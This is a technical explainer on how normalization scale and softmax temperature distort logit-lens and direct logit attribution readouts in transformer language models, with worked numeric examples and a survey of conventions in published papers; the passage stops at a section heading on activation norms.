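# How Norm and Temperature Confounds Distort Logit-Based Attributions in Transformers

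## From internal state to word probabilities, and three ways to read it early

Logit-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining the predictions of transformer language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots. Such a model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It does this through dozens of layers, each of which turns long vectors of numbers into other long vectors that mean nothing to a human reader. The network's last step converts a vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers can apply that step early, to a vector from the middle of the network or to the output of a single part of it, and the resulting words often make sense.

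The trick needs no extra training and only a few lines of code, so it has become a standard first step in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. *MicroLens* (2026) mentions that researchers have used such readouts to support claims that multilingual models pass through English and that models internally resolve multi-hop questions (ones that need an intermediate answer first).

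The last step divides the vector by its size and then exponentiates the scores, so a change of scale can change a word's probability. If that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 between two layers, the layers in between may have added evidence for the word, or they may have changed only the scale. Scale is therefore a confound, because changing it can produce the same rise as adding evidence.

### The forward pass

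Most current language models are pre-norm transformers, in which each layer normalizes its input before computing anything with it. Early transformers normalized the output of each block instead (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of d numbers that starts the residual stream at the token's position. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has d = 1,600, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 48 layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The heads and the MLP compute their outputs from a normalized copy of the stream, and the layer adds those outputs to the stream itself. Because layers only add to the stream, a component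 can remove earlier content only by adding its negative.

At the end of the last layer, L, the stream is therefore a plain sum, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress:

h_L = c₀ + c₁ + … + c_n

Here c₀ is the embedding and every other c is the output of one component. The embedding's term in this sum depends only on the current token, so it can encode only which tokens tend to follow that token. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack".

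The model then applies the final normalization and multiplies by the unembedding W_U, a matrix that holds one vector of d numbers per vocabulary token. A token's logit z is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the normalized state. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

z = W_U · Norm(h_L),  p = softmax(z)

### What normalization does to a vector

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which drops the centering:

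LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x),  where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

In these formulas, μ(x) is the mean of the d coordinates and σ(x) is their standard deviation. The model learns the gain vector γ and the bias vector β during training, and ⊙ denotes coordinate-wise multiplication. Implementations also add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Dividing by σ(x) gives every vector length √d, so it discards the vector's original length and keeps its direction.

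Most of this is harmless for interpretation because it is linear. Subtracting the mean amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix C, which deletes the part of the vector that is equal in all coordinates. The gain is a diagonal matrix. The bias contributes a constant to each logit. An analyst can multiply all of them into the unembedding once and for all, and what remains is

z = W h_L / s(h_L) + b,  with W = W_U · diag(γ) · C and b = W_U β

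where s is the normalization scale, σ(x) for LayerNorm and RMS(x) for RMSNorm. (With RMSNorm, C drops out and b is normally zero.) The division by s cannot join the other terms in the weights, because s depends on the input and changes from one token position to the next. Elhage and colleagues draw the line in the same place: they fold in everything except the division and treat that as a variable reweighting of the terms that pass through it. They even suggest training models with batch normalization, which divides by a fixed estimate once training is over, to be rid of the problem.

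Folding doesn't change the model's output probabilities, but it does change the intermediate values an analyst reads. *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, a documentation page for the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, warns that raw weights "produce different (wrong) attributions" in logit-lens and direct-attribution work. Older versions of the library folded and centered the weights on loading. The new loader, which Larson (2026) announced in April in *TransformerLens 3.0*, does neither by default, so a script ported without the call that enables them can print different attributions for the same model and prompt. A tutorial from Tuned Lens, a separate package, correctly loads the model with folding off because the package applies the final LayerNorm itself.

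### Temperature and the measures of confidence

The softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. With a temperature T it reads

p_t = exp(z_t / T) / Σ_v exp(z_v / T)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and T is 1 unless someone sets it otherwise. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, because the factor cancels. Multiplying every logit by the same number does change the result. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0:

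| Logits | Equivalent T | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.67, 0.25, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |

The tokens rank in the same order in every row, but the other values change. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and 1.10 nats when three tokens are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), measures how far a distribution q departs from a reference p. With the middle row as reference, it is 0.06 nats for the flatter distribution and 0.16 nats for the sharper one.

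A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match its success rate, so about 70% of the predictions it makes with probability 0.7 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If the top token is right two times in three, the middle row has almost no calibration error, the top row is underconfident by 0.16, and the bottom row is overconfident by 0.20, even though the answers are the same in all three rows.

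### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*. The idea is to take the stream h_ℓ after some earlier layer ℓ and treat it as if it were the final state. In its now usual form the readout is

z_ℓ = W_U · Norm_final(h_ℓ)

and a softmax turns z_ℓ into a distribution. As *What do your logits know?* (2026) puts it, these "pseudo-logits" are the prediction the model would make if no later layer added anything.

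In GPT-2's early layers, the lens gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. The guesses then improved, and the distributions often came close to the final one well before the last layer. One exception was a text that called for a repeat of the rare word "plasma", which appeared only in the very last layers. A commenter on the post noted that a paper on BERT had described essentially the same technique a few months earlier.

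The main text of nostalgebraist's post describes only multiplying by the transposed embedding matrix, which serves as GPT-2's unembedding. A note for experts adds that the activations are block outputs "after layer norm, but before the learned point-wise transformation". The original lens therefore centered each vector and divided by its scale, but left out the gain and bias. In the comments, nostalgebraist describes the normalized vectors as having mean 0 and "L2 norm 1", which is probably loose wording for unit variance. The standard formula gives a length of √1,600 = 40, so taking the comment literally would shrink all the logits by a factor of 40. An edit from May 2021 links to a new notebook that applies the lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, examines attention and MLP blocks separately, and tests a variant of the decoder. The edit says the variant helped "dramatically"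 with some models but does not describe it.

Later work mostly applies the complete final normalization, including gain and bias. At the last layer, this must reproduce the model's real output, which *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks on every prompt. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) instead normalizes a mid-layer state with the "corresponding" normalization layer, apparently the one belonging to the attention or MLP block ahead, which would keep the same division but apply a different gain. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes the lens as W_U h_ℓ, without normalization. This may be shorthand, since the survey omits normalization from its account of the transformer for simplicity, but code that followed the formula exactly would produce logits that scale with the length of h_ℓ.

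Researchers use the lens to see when a prediction forms. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual display, a grid of layers against token positions in which each cell shows the top token and is colored by probability, rank or entropy. The original post colored its grids by the top token's logit, by the rank of the model's eventual answer and by KL divergence from the final distribution. Temperature affects all of these quantities except the top token and the ranks.

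*Semantic Gravity Wells*, which studies instructions that forbid a word, traces the word's probability through 28 layers. It finds the probability near zero up to layer 21 and concludes that the model has not yet "decided" on any token. That may be right, but a very flat distribution over a large vocabulary also gives every token a probability near zero, including the one ranked first. A plot of ranks would distinguish the two cases. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) depends even more on scale, because it computes confidence and ECE from the lens at each layer of a model that labels news as real or fake. It cautions that in the middle layers the top token is often an ordinary word rather than one of the two answer letters.

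The best-known refinement, the tuned lens, puts a fitted affine map for each layer in front of the unembedding.

### Direct logit attribution

The logit lens reads everything the model has accumulated up to some layer. Direct logit attribution (DLA) asks what one component contributed. Since the final state is a sum, its dot product with a token's vector is a sum too, and each component can have its own term:

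DLA_i(t) = w_t · c_i / s(h_L)

where w_t is token t's row of the folded matrix W. Added up over all components, and with the constant b_t, these terms give the token's logit exactly. They do so only because each one uses the same divisor, the scale of the full state, which the analyst records during the forward pass and then holds fixed. When the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the final logit a linear function of the summed layer outputs, that is true on this condition. Ferrando and colleagues write the same decomposition with the normalization left out altogether.

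The documentation of TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* explains why the scale is frozen. The scale is a property of the whole stream at a position, so normalizing each component separately would be wrong. In its worked example, which uses a very small model and the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the", the output of attention layer 3 has the largest DLA for " road" among the attention layers and embeddings.

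In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) trace DLA to nostalgebraist, to Elhage and colleagues, and to a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues on how GPT-2 picks the right name in sentences about two people. The name task also popularized the logit difference, such as the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". To attribute this difference instead of the logit of "Mary" alone, one replaces w_t in the formula with w_Mary − w_John, which cancels anything that raises both logits equally.

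*Summing Up The Facts* uses DLA to study how Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". It splits each attention head's DLA by the token the head drew on. Some heads took nearly all of their contribution from the subject, the Colosseum, and promoted facts about it whatever the question was. Others drew on the words "country of" and promoted many countries at once. The model gave the correct answer because these contributions added up. The paper also notes that a head's DLA varies somewhat from prompt to prompt because the norm of the residual stream varies.

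DLA measures only a head's direct effect on the logits. A head in layer 5 may matter mainly because a head in layer 9 uses its output, and DLA attributes that influence to the layer 9 head.

### Partial-sum decompositions

One can also choose any set S of components, add up their outputs and run the result through the last step as if it were a complete state:

z_S = W_U · Norm_final(Σ c_i for i in S)

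The logit lens at layer ℓ is the special case in which S contains everything up to that layer. Analysts often subtract the readout at one layer from the readout at the next and attribute the difference to the layer in between. S can also be all the attention outputs, all the MLP outputs, or a single block, as in *TriLens* (2026). At every layer, *TriLens* computes the entropy of the lens distribution for the stream, the attention output alone and the MLP output alone, and it uses the three resulting curves to detect hallucinations.

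Unlike DLA, *TriLens* applies the final normalization directly to each isolated output, so the divisor comes from that output rather than the full state. An MLP output one tenth as long as the full state therefore gets logits ten times as large as its DLA (leaving the constant b aside), and the distribution looks correspondingly more certain. This is not a problem for a detector, because its inputs only have to correlate with hallucination, but the logits would be a very inaccurate measure of how strongly the MLP pushed the model toward a word.

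Software can mix the conventions. TransformerLens documents one normalization function for both accumulated states and single components, and it reuses the cached scale. A logit lens built with this function divides every layer's state by the last layer's scale. In the chicken example, the library prints only the rank of " road", which goes from 4,442 at the embedding to 78 with two layers to go, back up to 387, and finally to 6. A fresh division at each layer would leave these ranks unchanged, but it would change any probabilities or entropies computed with the same code.

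### Where scale passes for content

Two readouts can thus rank the same tokens in the same order but differ in confidence, for either of two reasons. The first is the length of the vectors. If the analyst skips the normalization or freezes its scale, doubling a vector's length without changing its direction doubles its logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the top probability rises from 0.67 to 0.87. Recomputing the scale removes this effect because it divides out the vector's length. It doesn't remove the second, which comes from the share of the vector that lies in the unembedding null space, the directions that W_U maps to almost nothing. Suppose a state has logits 2, 1 and 0, and the next layer adds a vector that lies entirely in those directions and doubles the state's length. The dot product with each token's vector stays the same while the scale doubles, so the logits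 fall to 1, 0.5 and 0 and the top probability drops from 0.67 to 0.51. On a logit-lens plot, the layer would appear to have added evidence against the leading word, although it added no evidence about any word.

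## What the algebra says about scale and attribution

Whether the length of an internal vector affects a readout depends on the number by which the analyst divides it. Zhang and Sennrich, who introduced RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), give the property that matters here. For any positive number a,

RMS(a·x) = a · RMS(x), so RMSNorm(a·x) = γ ⊙ (a·x) / (a · RMS(x)) = RMSNorm(x)

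The factor a cancels, and it also cancels in LayerNorm because the mean and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to a. The cancellation is inexact only because of ε, the small constant under the square root. With ε = 0.00001, a vector whose RMS is 1 is almost unchanged by ε, while a vector whose RMS is 0.01 comes out about 5% shorter than it would without ε.

### One trajectory under three conventions

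Ignoring the constant b, let y_ℓ = W h_ℓ / s(h_ℓ) be the logits from a lens that recomputes the scale at layer ℓ. Algebraically, the two common alternatives differ from y_ℓ only by a factor.

Final scale frozen: W h_ℓ / s(h_L) = [s(h_ℓ) / s(h_L)] · y_ℓ

No normalization: W h_ℓ = s(h_ℓ) · y_ℓ

Multiplying all logits by k has the same effect as dividing them by a temperature of 1/k. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, call k the inverse temperature and show that entropy changes with k at the rate −k · Var(z), where Var(z) is the variance of the logits over tokens drawn from the rescaled distribution. Because variance is never negative, increasing k never makes the distribution at a given token position flatter.

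A model with two dimensions and two tokens, A and B, is enough to show the consequences. The unembedding vectors are (3, 0) for A and (0, 3) for B, the gain is 1, and there is no bias. The early state is (0.4, 0.3) and the final state is (4, 3), which is ten times as long and points the same way. Their RMS values are 0.354 and 3.54. RMSNorm maps both states to (1.13, 0.85), which gives logits of 3.39 for A and 2.55 for B. With two tokens, the softmax depends only on A's logit minus B's, which is 0.85 before rounding, so p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.85)) = 0.70 for both states.

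| Convention | A's lead, early | p(A), early | A's lead, final | p(A), final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale recomputed | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Final scale frozen | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| No normalization | 0.30 | 0.57 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

Recomputing the scale suggests that the model's answer was settled early. With the frozen scale, the early layer seems to give nearly even probabilities, which later layers then separate. Without normalization, the model seems to go from a mild preference to near certainty, although the actual output probability is only 0.70. The frozen readout correctly shows that a tenth of A's final lead was in the stream at the early layer and that later layers supplied the rest. However, applying a softmax to that tenth does not give the model's confidence at that layer. The stream usually gets longer with depth in real models, so a frozen scale tends to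 flatten their early-layer probabilities too.

The bias b of a LayerNorm does not grow or shrink with the state, so a lens with a frozen scale computes k·y_ℓ + b, where y_ℓ again excludes b. When k is small, b dominates and the tokens it favors rank highest. The frozen scale then changes the order of the tokens as well as their probabilities. An analyst can avoid this by leaving b out or recomputing the scale.

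Published methods use all three conventions. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* recomputes the scale at every layer. *ConfLayers* (2026), which speeds up text generation by skipping layers, applies the unembedding to attention and MLP outputs and uses the entropy of the result as a confidence score. Its description of this step includes no normalization. If the code matches that description, a component that writes longer vectors gets a higher confidence score. This does no harm if the score still picks good layers to skip, but the score does not measure what the layer predicts.

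Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, write the final logits as a sum of one term per module (embedding, attention or MLP), with the final scale frozen. To measure how far each module is from the right answer, they apply a softmax to its term. A module that supplies a small part of the stream gets a nearly flat distribution, whatever its direction. To measure the whole model's error, they apply a softmax to the average of the terms. Averaging leaves the top token unchanged, but as printed, the formula divides the real logits by the number of modules. Llama 2 7B has 65 modules, so this amounts to a temperature of 65, which shrinks a lead of 10 logits to 0.15. An error computed this way depends on the model's depth as well as its predictions.

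### What sets sharpness once length is gone

Recomputing the scale removes length, but the resulting distributions still differ in sharpness. Derivation: with RMSNorm, the lead of token t over token u is

(w_t − w_u) · h / s(h) = √d · ‖w_t − w_u‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the state and the difference of the two tokens' vectors. The dimension d and the length of w_t − w_u are constants of the model, so only the angle can vary. A renormalized lens gives a confident distribution when the state points toward one token's vector and away from the others.

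The angle also depends on how much of the state lies in the unembedding null space. If v is the part of the state h that the unembedding maps to logits and n is the part in the null space, adding n multiplies every logit by ‖v‖ / ‖h‖. For example, if the two-token model has a third coordinate in the null space, moving from (4, 3, 0) to (4, 3, 12) has the same effect as a temperature of 13/5 = 2.6 and lowers p(A) from 0.74 to 0.60. A renormalized lens curve can therefore rise with depth because later layers turn v toward the winning token, or because n's share of the state shrinks.

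### The Jacobian and the parallel part

The same division causes a different problem when the analyst wants to split one logit among many components. The Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of a function's output with respect to its input, makes the problem visible. Derivation: write RMSNorm without its gain as √d · x / ‖x‖ and apply the product rule. Differentiating x gives the identity matrix I, and differentiating 1/‖x‖ gives −x xᵀ/‖x‖³, so

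J(x) = (√d / ‖x‖) · (I − x xᵀ / ‖x‖²)

The bracketed matrix removes the part of a vector that lies along x, because a small step in that direction changes only the length of x, and the normalization undoes that change. The same matrix appears in Zhang and Sennrich's analysis of training gradients. *Observable Propagation* (2023) gives the LayerNorm version, which also subtracts the mean.

It follows that J(x)·x = 0. Gradient-based attribution multiplies each component's output by the logit's gradient, which gives component i the term w · J(h_L) c_i. The components add up to h_L, so these terms add up to w · J(h_L) h_L, which is zero. DLA terms add up to the logit apart from b.

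In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found this failure in Gradient × Input, a standard method that explains a network's output by multiplying each input by its derivative. They show that only a fraction ε / (ε + Var(x)) of the total attribution remains after passing through LayerNorm, or about one part in 100,000 when the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001. They call this a "relevance collapse" and restore the total by treating the divisor as a constant when computing gradients. Applying this fix to the final normalization alone turns gradient attribution into DLA.

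The remedy makes the terms add up, but it also credits components for length that the normalization would have divided out. If we remove (0.8, 0.6), a vector of length 1 that points the same way as the final state (4, 3), the remaining state is (3.2, 2.4). The normalization restores its length, so A's lead stays at 0.85 and the direct effect is zero. DLA nevertheless gives the vector (3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.6) / 3.54 = 0.17. If we instead remove (0.6, −0.8), which is perpendicular to the state, the remaining state is (3.4, 3.8). B overtakes A, and A's lead falls from 0.85 to −0.33. The direct effect is 1.18, and DLA gives nearly the same value, 1.19.

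The size of the parallel error follows from subtracting the gradient term from the DLA term:

DLA_i − w · J(h_L) c_i = f_i · (w · h_L / s(h_L)), where f_i = h_L · c_i / ‖h_L‖²

Here f_i is the share of the final state's length that component i supplies, and the shares add up to 1. DLA adds f_i times the logit to each component's gradient term. The gradient terms add up to zero, so these additions account for the entire logit. In the example, f is 0.2 and the lead is 0.85, which gives the 0.17. If the correct token's logit is 15 and its lead over a rival is 2, a head that supplies 1% of the final state gets an extra 0.15 on the single logit but only 0.02 on the logit difference. The error is small for most heads and for logit differences, but large for the few components that make up much of the state.

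DLA can also miss an effect entirely. The vector (1, 1) raises A and B equally, so its DLA on A's lead is zero. But removing it from (4, 3) leaves (3, 2), which has the same gap between its coordinates and a smaller norm. Normalization then divides that gap by a smaller number, so A's lead grows from 0.85 to 1.18, and p(A) from 0.70 to 0.76.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how much this second route matters when the input changes. They deleted one sentence at a time from yes-or-no reading questions and split the change in the answer's log-odds exactly into a part from the change in the final state, at the old scale, and a part from the change in scale. Across open Llama and Qwen models, the scale part was 6.0–16.2% of the other part in absolute size, and it had the opposite sign about half the time. The scale therefore did not systematically favor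 one answer, but its effect was too large to ignore for an individual prompt. These percentages need not hold for the removal of a single head, because deleting a sentence makes every layer recompute its output.

Some methods go further than DLA and drop parts of the Jacobian to save work. *Observable Propagation* omits the bracket because deleting one direction among many barely shortens a readout vector. This approximates the vector's length reasonably well but changes the sum of the attributions. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) derives the full Jacobian and then replaces it with the identity matrix. This also drops the division by the scale, so the same score at different generation steps may correspond to different changes in the logits.

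### The same two components, seven ways

Suppose two components wrote the final state, one adding (4, 0) and the other (0, 3). The first pushes only toward A and the second only toward B, and A leads by 0.85. Each row below shows a different convention for dividing that lead between the two components.

| Convention | Credit to (4, 0) | Credit to (0, 3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final scale frozen (DLA) | 3.39 | −2.55 | 0.85 |
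| No normalization | 12.00 | −9.00 | 3.00 |
| Each vector normalized alone | 4.24 | −4.24 | 0 |
| Gradient times component | 2.85 | −2.85 | 0 |
| Renormalized running sum, (4, 0) first | 4.24 | −3.39 | 0.85 |
| Renormalized running sum, (0, 3) first | 5.09 | −4.24 | 0.85 |
| Direct effect of removal | 5.09 | −3.39 | 1.70 |

All seven show the same component helping A, but they differ on almost everything else. The direct effects add up to twice the actual lead because removing either vector also changes the divisor for the other. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) treats DLA as an approximation to this last row, and ablations on real models can test how close the approximation is.

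Several papers define DLA with formulas from other rows. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) writes out the decomposition "ignoring layer normalization". *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) also gives a formula without the final normalization, although the total in its main example is in the model's real units. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%. The natural logarithm of their ratio, 22, is 3.1, which matches the logit difference stated in the paper.

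*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) applies the final LayerNorm to each attention head's output separately, as in the third row and as *TriLens* does with whole blocks. A head with almost no output then looks as strong as one whose output makes up most of the residual stream. In the two-component example, the contributions then cancel exactly, even though A is ahead.

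### Credit that depends on order

In the running-sum rows, the credit of (4, 0) rises from 4.24 to 5.09 when it comes second instead of first. The vector and the final state are the same, but the divisor changes at each stage of the sum. A component that comes last gets exactly its direct effect, because removing it undoes the last addition. *MambaLIFT* (2026), a method for explaining an image-recognition model, notes more generally that allocating credit step by step assigns every interaction to the factor that changes last. A transformer fixes the order of its layers, so one may regard layer-by-layer credit as a fact about the computation. But the heads within a layer run in parallel, so any order among them is the analyst's choice.

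Converting logits to probabilities adds another kind of order dependence, which remains even if the scale never changes. With two tokens, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is the lead. The derivative is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. Suppose the lead starts at −4 and two layers each add 2. The first layer raises p from 0.02 to 0.12, and the second raises it from 0.12 to 0.50. Measured by change in probability, the first layer contributes 0.10 and the second 0.38, although both add the same amount to the lead. If the layers swapped places, their measured contributions would swap too.

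With a whole vocabulary, the effect depends on every token's current probability. *ACE* (2025), a method for editing facts stored in models, gives the first-order formula for the log-probability of a word w:

Δ log p(w) ≈ (1 − p(w)) Δz_w − Σ p(k) Δz_k, summed over all other tokens k

A component that raises z_w by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged adds almost 1 to log p(w) when w is unlikely, and almost nothing when w is nearly certain.

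Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, show how the choice of measure shifts conclusions about where a model stores facts. They ranked MLP neurons in Llama-7B, which has 32 layers, by how much adding each one to the running sum raised the correct answer's probability or log-probability. The top neurons were in layers 23–31 when ranked by the increase in probability, and in layers 17–31 when ranked by the increase in log-probability.

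To find out why, they divided the straight line from the first state to the last into 60 equal steps and measured the answer's probability at each point, from 0 to 60. The log-probability rose almost linearly up to point 40 and then more slowly, while most of the rise in probability came between points 40 and 60. Their formulas omit the final normalization, so every step changes a given logit by the same amount, and the bend in both curves must come from the softmax.

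They also checked the rankings by setting the top ten neurons to zero in each sentence. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 21.5% to 9.2% with neurons chosen by log-probability and to 10.0% with neurons chosen by probability. Both measures find neurons that matter, and log-probability does slightly better. But their top neurons are in different layers, so the choice of measure affects conclusions about where the model decides. Zeroing the ten neurons with the longest output vectors had almost no effect, leaving the probability at 21.3%.

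Some researchers avoid the problem by working only with logits. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) does so because the gradient through the softmax vanishes for confident predictions. It acknowledges that this approach misses heads that suppress an answer, and mentions raising the temperature as a possible remedy.

*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) instead divides up the probability itself. The method follows a path through the model's successive states, including the normalization and the softmax, and credits each segment of the path to the layer where it ends. The credits add up exactly to the total change in probability. Nguyen's proof shows that each credit equals the logit lens probability at one chosen layer minus the probability at the previous chosen layer.

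This makes the result depend on which layers the analyst picks. In Nguyen's example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", and layer 12 gets 0.96 of the probability of "capital". Layer 12 is the first layer in the table, so that number covers everything the first twelve layers did. Nguyen acknowledges this dependence and proposes ablations to check whether the prediction needs the layers with the most credit. Exact addition can't show whether it does. It also can't separate scale from content, because a layer that writes only into the unembedding null space still changes the lens probability and gets credit or blame for the change.

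### A constant the softmax ignores

A constant added to every logit cancels in the softmax, but not in a logit-based attribution for a single token. Yu and Ananiadou give an example with four tokens, whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and whose probabilities are 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. One neuron adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to the logits, and another adds 6, 4, 4 and 4. Either neuron changes the probabilities to 0.20, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.53, but the second would get twice the first's attribution score for the first token. For the second token, the neurons would get positive scores of 1 and 4, even though each lowers that token's probability from 0.09 to 0.07.

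The usual fix is to center the logits. In a study of how DeepMind's Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) subtracts from each component's contribution its mean over either the full vocabulary or the possible answers. Centering changes the values for both of Yu and Ananiadou's neurons to 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Taking the difference between two logits also removes the constant.

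Centering makes the attribution well defined, but not equal to the effect on probability. The formula from *ACE* subtracts an average weighted by probability, whereas centering weights all tokens equally. Suppose two tokens share nearly all the probability, and a component adds 2 to both of their logits without changing the logits of 50,000 other tokens. The centered attribution for each of the two is almost 2, though their probabilities barely change. Subtracting the mean over the possible answers instead, or using the logit difference between the two tokens, would correctly give zero.

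None of this removes the scale of the logits. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* also computes confidence from the two answer letters alone. This confidence depends only on the difference between their logits, so adding a constant to both doesn't change it, but multiplying both by a factor can.

### What survives a change of scale

Mattei and Loureiro prove that, of all the ways to transform logits by a matrix and an offset, the only ones that never change the top token are those that multiply all logits by the same positive number and add the same amount to each. An analyst who checks only whether the lens has the right top token would therefore not notice an error in scale or a uniform shift.

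The same fact has a useful side, since some results hold whatever the scale. At a single token position, a common factor leaves intact

- the ranking of the tokens,
- the sign of every logit difference, and
- the ratio of any two logit differences.

If one head's DLA on "Mary" minus "John" is three times another's, dividing both by the same number leaves it three times as large. In the table of two components, the ratio is −4/3 both with the frozen scale and with no normalization. It changes in the other rows, where the two vectors do not share a divisor.

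*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) reports a case of this kind in a real model. Its main analysis applies the logit lens to MLP neurons that help GPT-2 complete year ranges, as in "the war lasted from 1732 to 17". An appendix repeats the analysis by changing only the direct path from each neuron to the output and measuring the change in the logits. The results differed from the lens results "only in magnitude", so the conclusions about which years each neuron promotes did not depend on the scale. The two methods could still have disagreed if the neurons had contributed a large share of the final state.

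Ratios are not preserved across positions, because each position has its own scale. Suppose a head writes the same vector at two positions, with a projection of 2 on the logit difference, and the scales are 2 and 10. Its DLA is 1.0 at the first and 0.2 at the second. The average, 0.6, comes mostly from the position with the smaller scale. It measures how much the head moved the logits, so it is misleading as a measure of how much the head wrote.

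### Exact bookkeeping and Hewitt's objection

Freezing the scale describes one forward pass exactly, because the divisor is the one the model used. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) rely on this in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* to trace the decisions of a small model trained on Othello. They hold the standard deviation in each LayerNorm constant and follow contributions back from the output through earlier components. They do this instead of activation patching, which replaces internal values with values from another input. Patching requires many more runs and can put the model into states it never reaches in normal use.

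Logit prisms extend this decomposition to the whole network by also treating attention weights and the gates in the MLP activation functions as constants. An analyst can then split a logit by layer, then by head or neuron, and then by input token, with no remainder at any step. Golden (2025) tested how exact such a decomposition is in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. Golden froze all of these quantities at their values for one prompt, computed a single matrix per input token, and multiplied each matrix by its token's embedding. For models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, the sum of these products reproduced the final output vector with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. The ordinary Jacobian, which lets the frozen quantities vary, did not reproduce it. The match holds only for the prompt used, and Golden notes that it fails even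 for nearby inputs.

In an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt objects to the conclusion, often drawn from this additive structure, that the residual stream is linear, and asks what it is supposed to be linear in. A late state is the sum of all earlier outputs, each with a weight of 1. But if someone adds a vector v to the stream at an early layer, every later layer receives a different input and responds nonlinearly, so the late state does not simply change by v. Hewitt adds that the final state of a network with no residual stream is also a weighted sum of layer outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last layer's output and 0 on all the others. If being a sum were enough to justify the logit lens, it would also justify using the lens on that network, where nobody expects a middle layer to make sense in the last layer's vocabulary.

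Hewitt accepts that log-probabilities are linear in the last layer's state, up to the softmax's shared constant, and that the lens may well work in practice, perhaps because residual connections make additive solutions easy to learn. Hewitt claims only that the architecture doesn't guarantee this, so the lens has to be validated by its results. Chlenski and colleagues take the other view, at least in passing, when they derive from additivity that reading out any intermediate state gives "a valid log-odds estimate" at that depth. Their own data fit Hewitt's view better, since lens readouts from pairs of open models showed low agreement in the early layers, and agreement emerged only about halfway through.

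The algebra supports Hewitt on the lens and those who treat DLA as bookkeeping on DLA. DLA uses only the last state, where log-probabilities are linear after the normalization, and the scale it freezes is the one the model used. The logit lens requires an additional assumption about the layers it leaves out. In the two-token example, the later layers added (3.6, 2.7), in the same proportion as the early state, so the renormalized lens was exactly right from the start. Had they added (0, 3) instead, the final state would have been (0.4, 3.3). The early readout for A would still have been 0.70, but its final probability would have been about 0.02, which could not have been predicted from the early state alone.

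DLA is also limited in what it can predict about interventions, because of Hewitt's point about later layers. The study of Chinchilla identified 45 components with large direct effects on the answer, then patched each one and let the outputs of later layers change. The total effects followed the direct effects "only somewhat", and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

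## Measurements of activation norms in trained models

Whether the normalization scale is frozen or recomputed affects the readouts only to the extent that the compared states differ in length. In trained models, lengths vary a great deal between layers and between tokens.

### Growth with depth in GPT-2 and similar models

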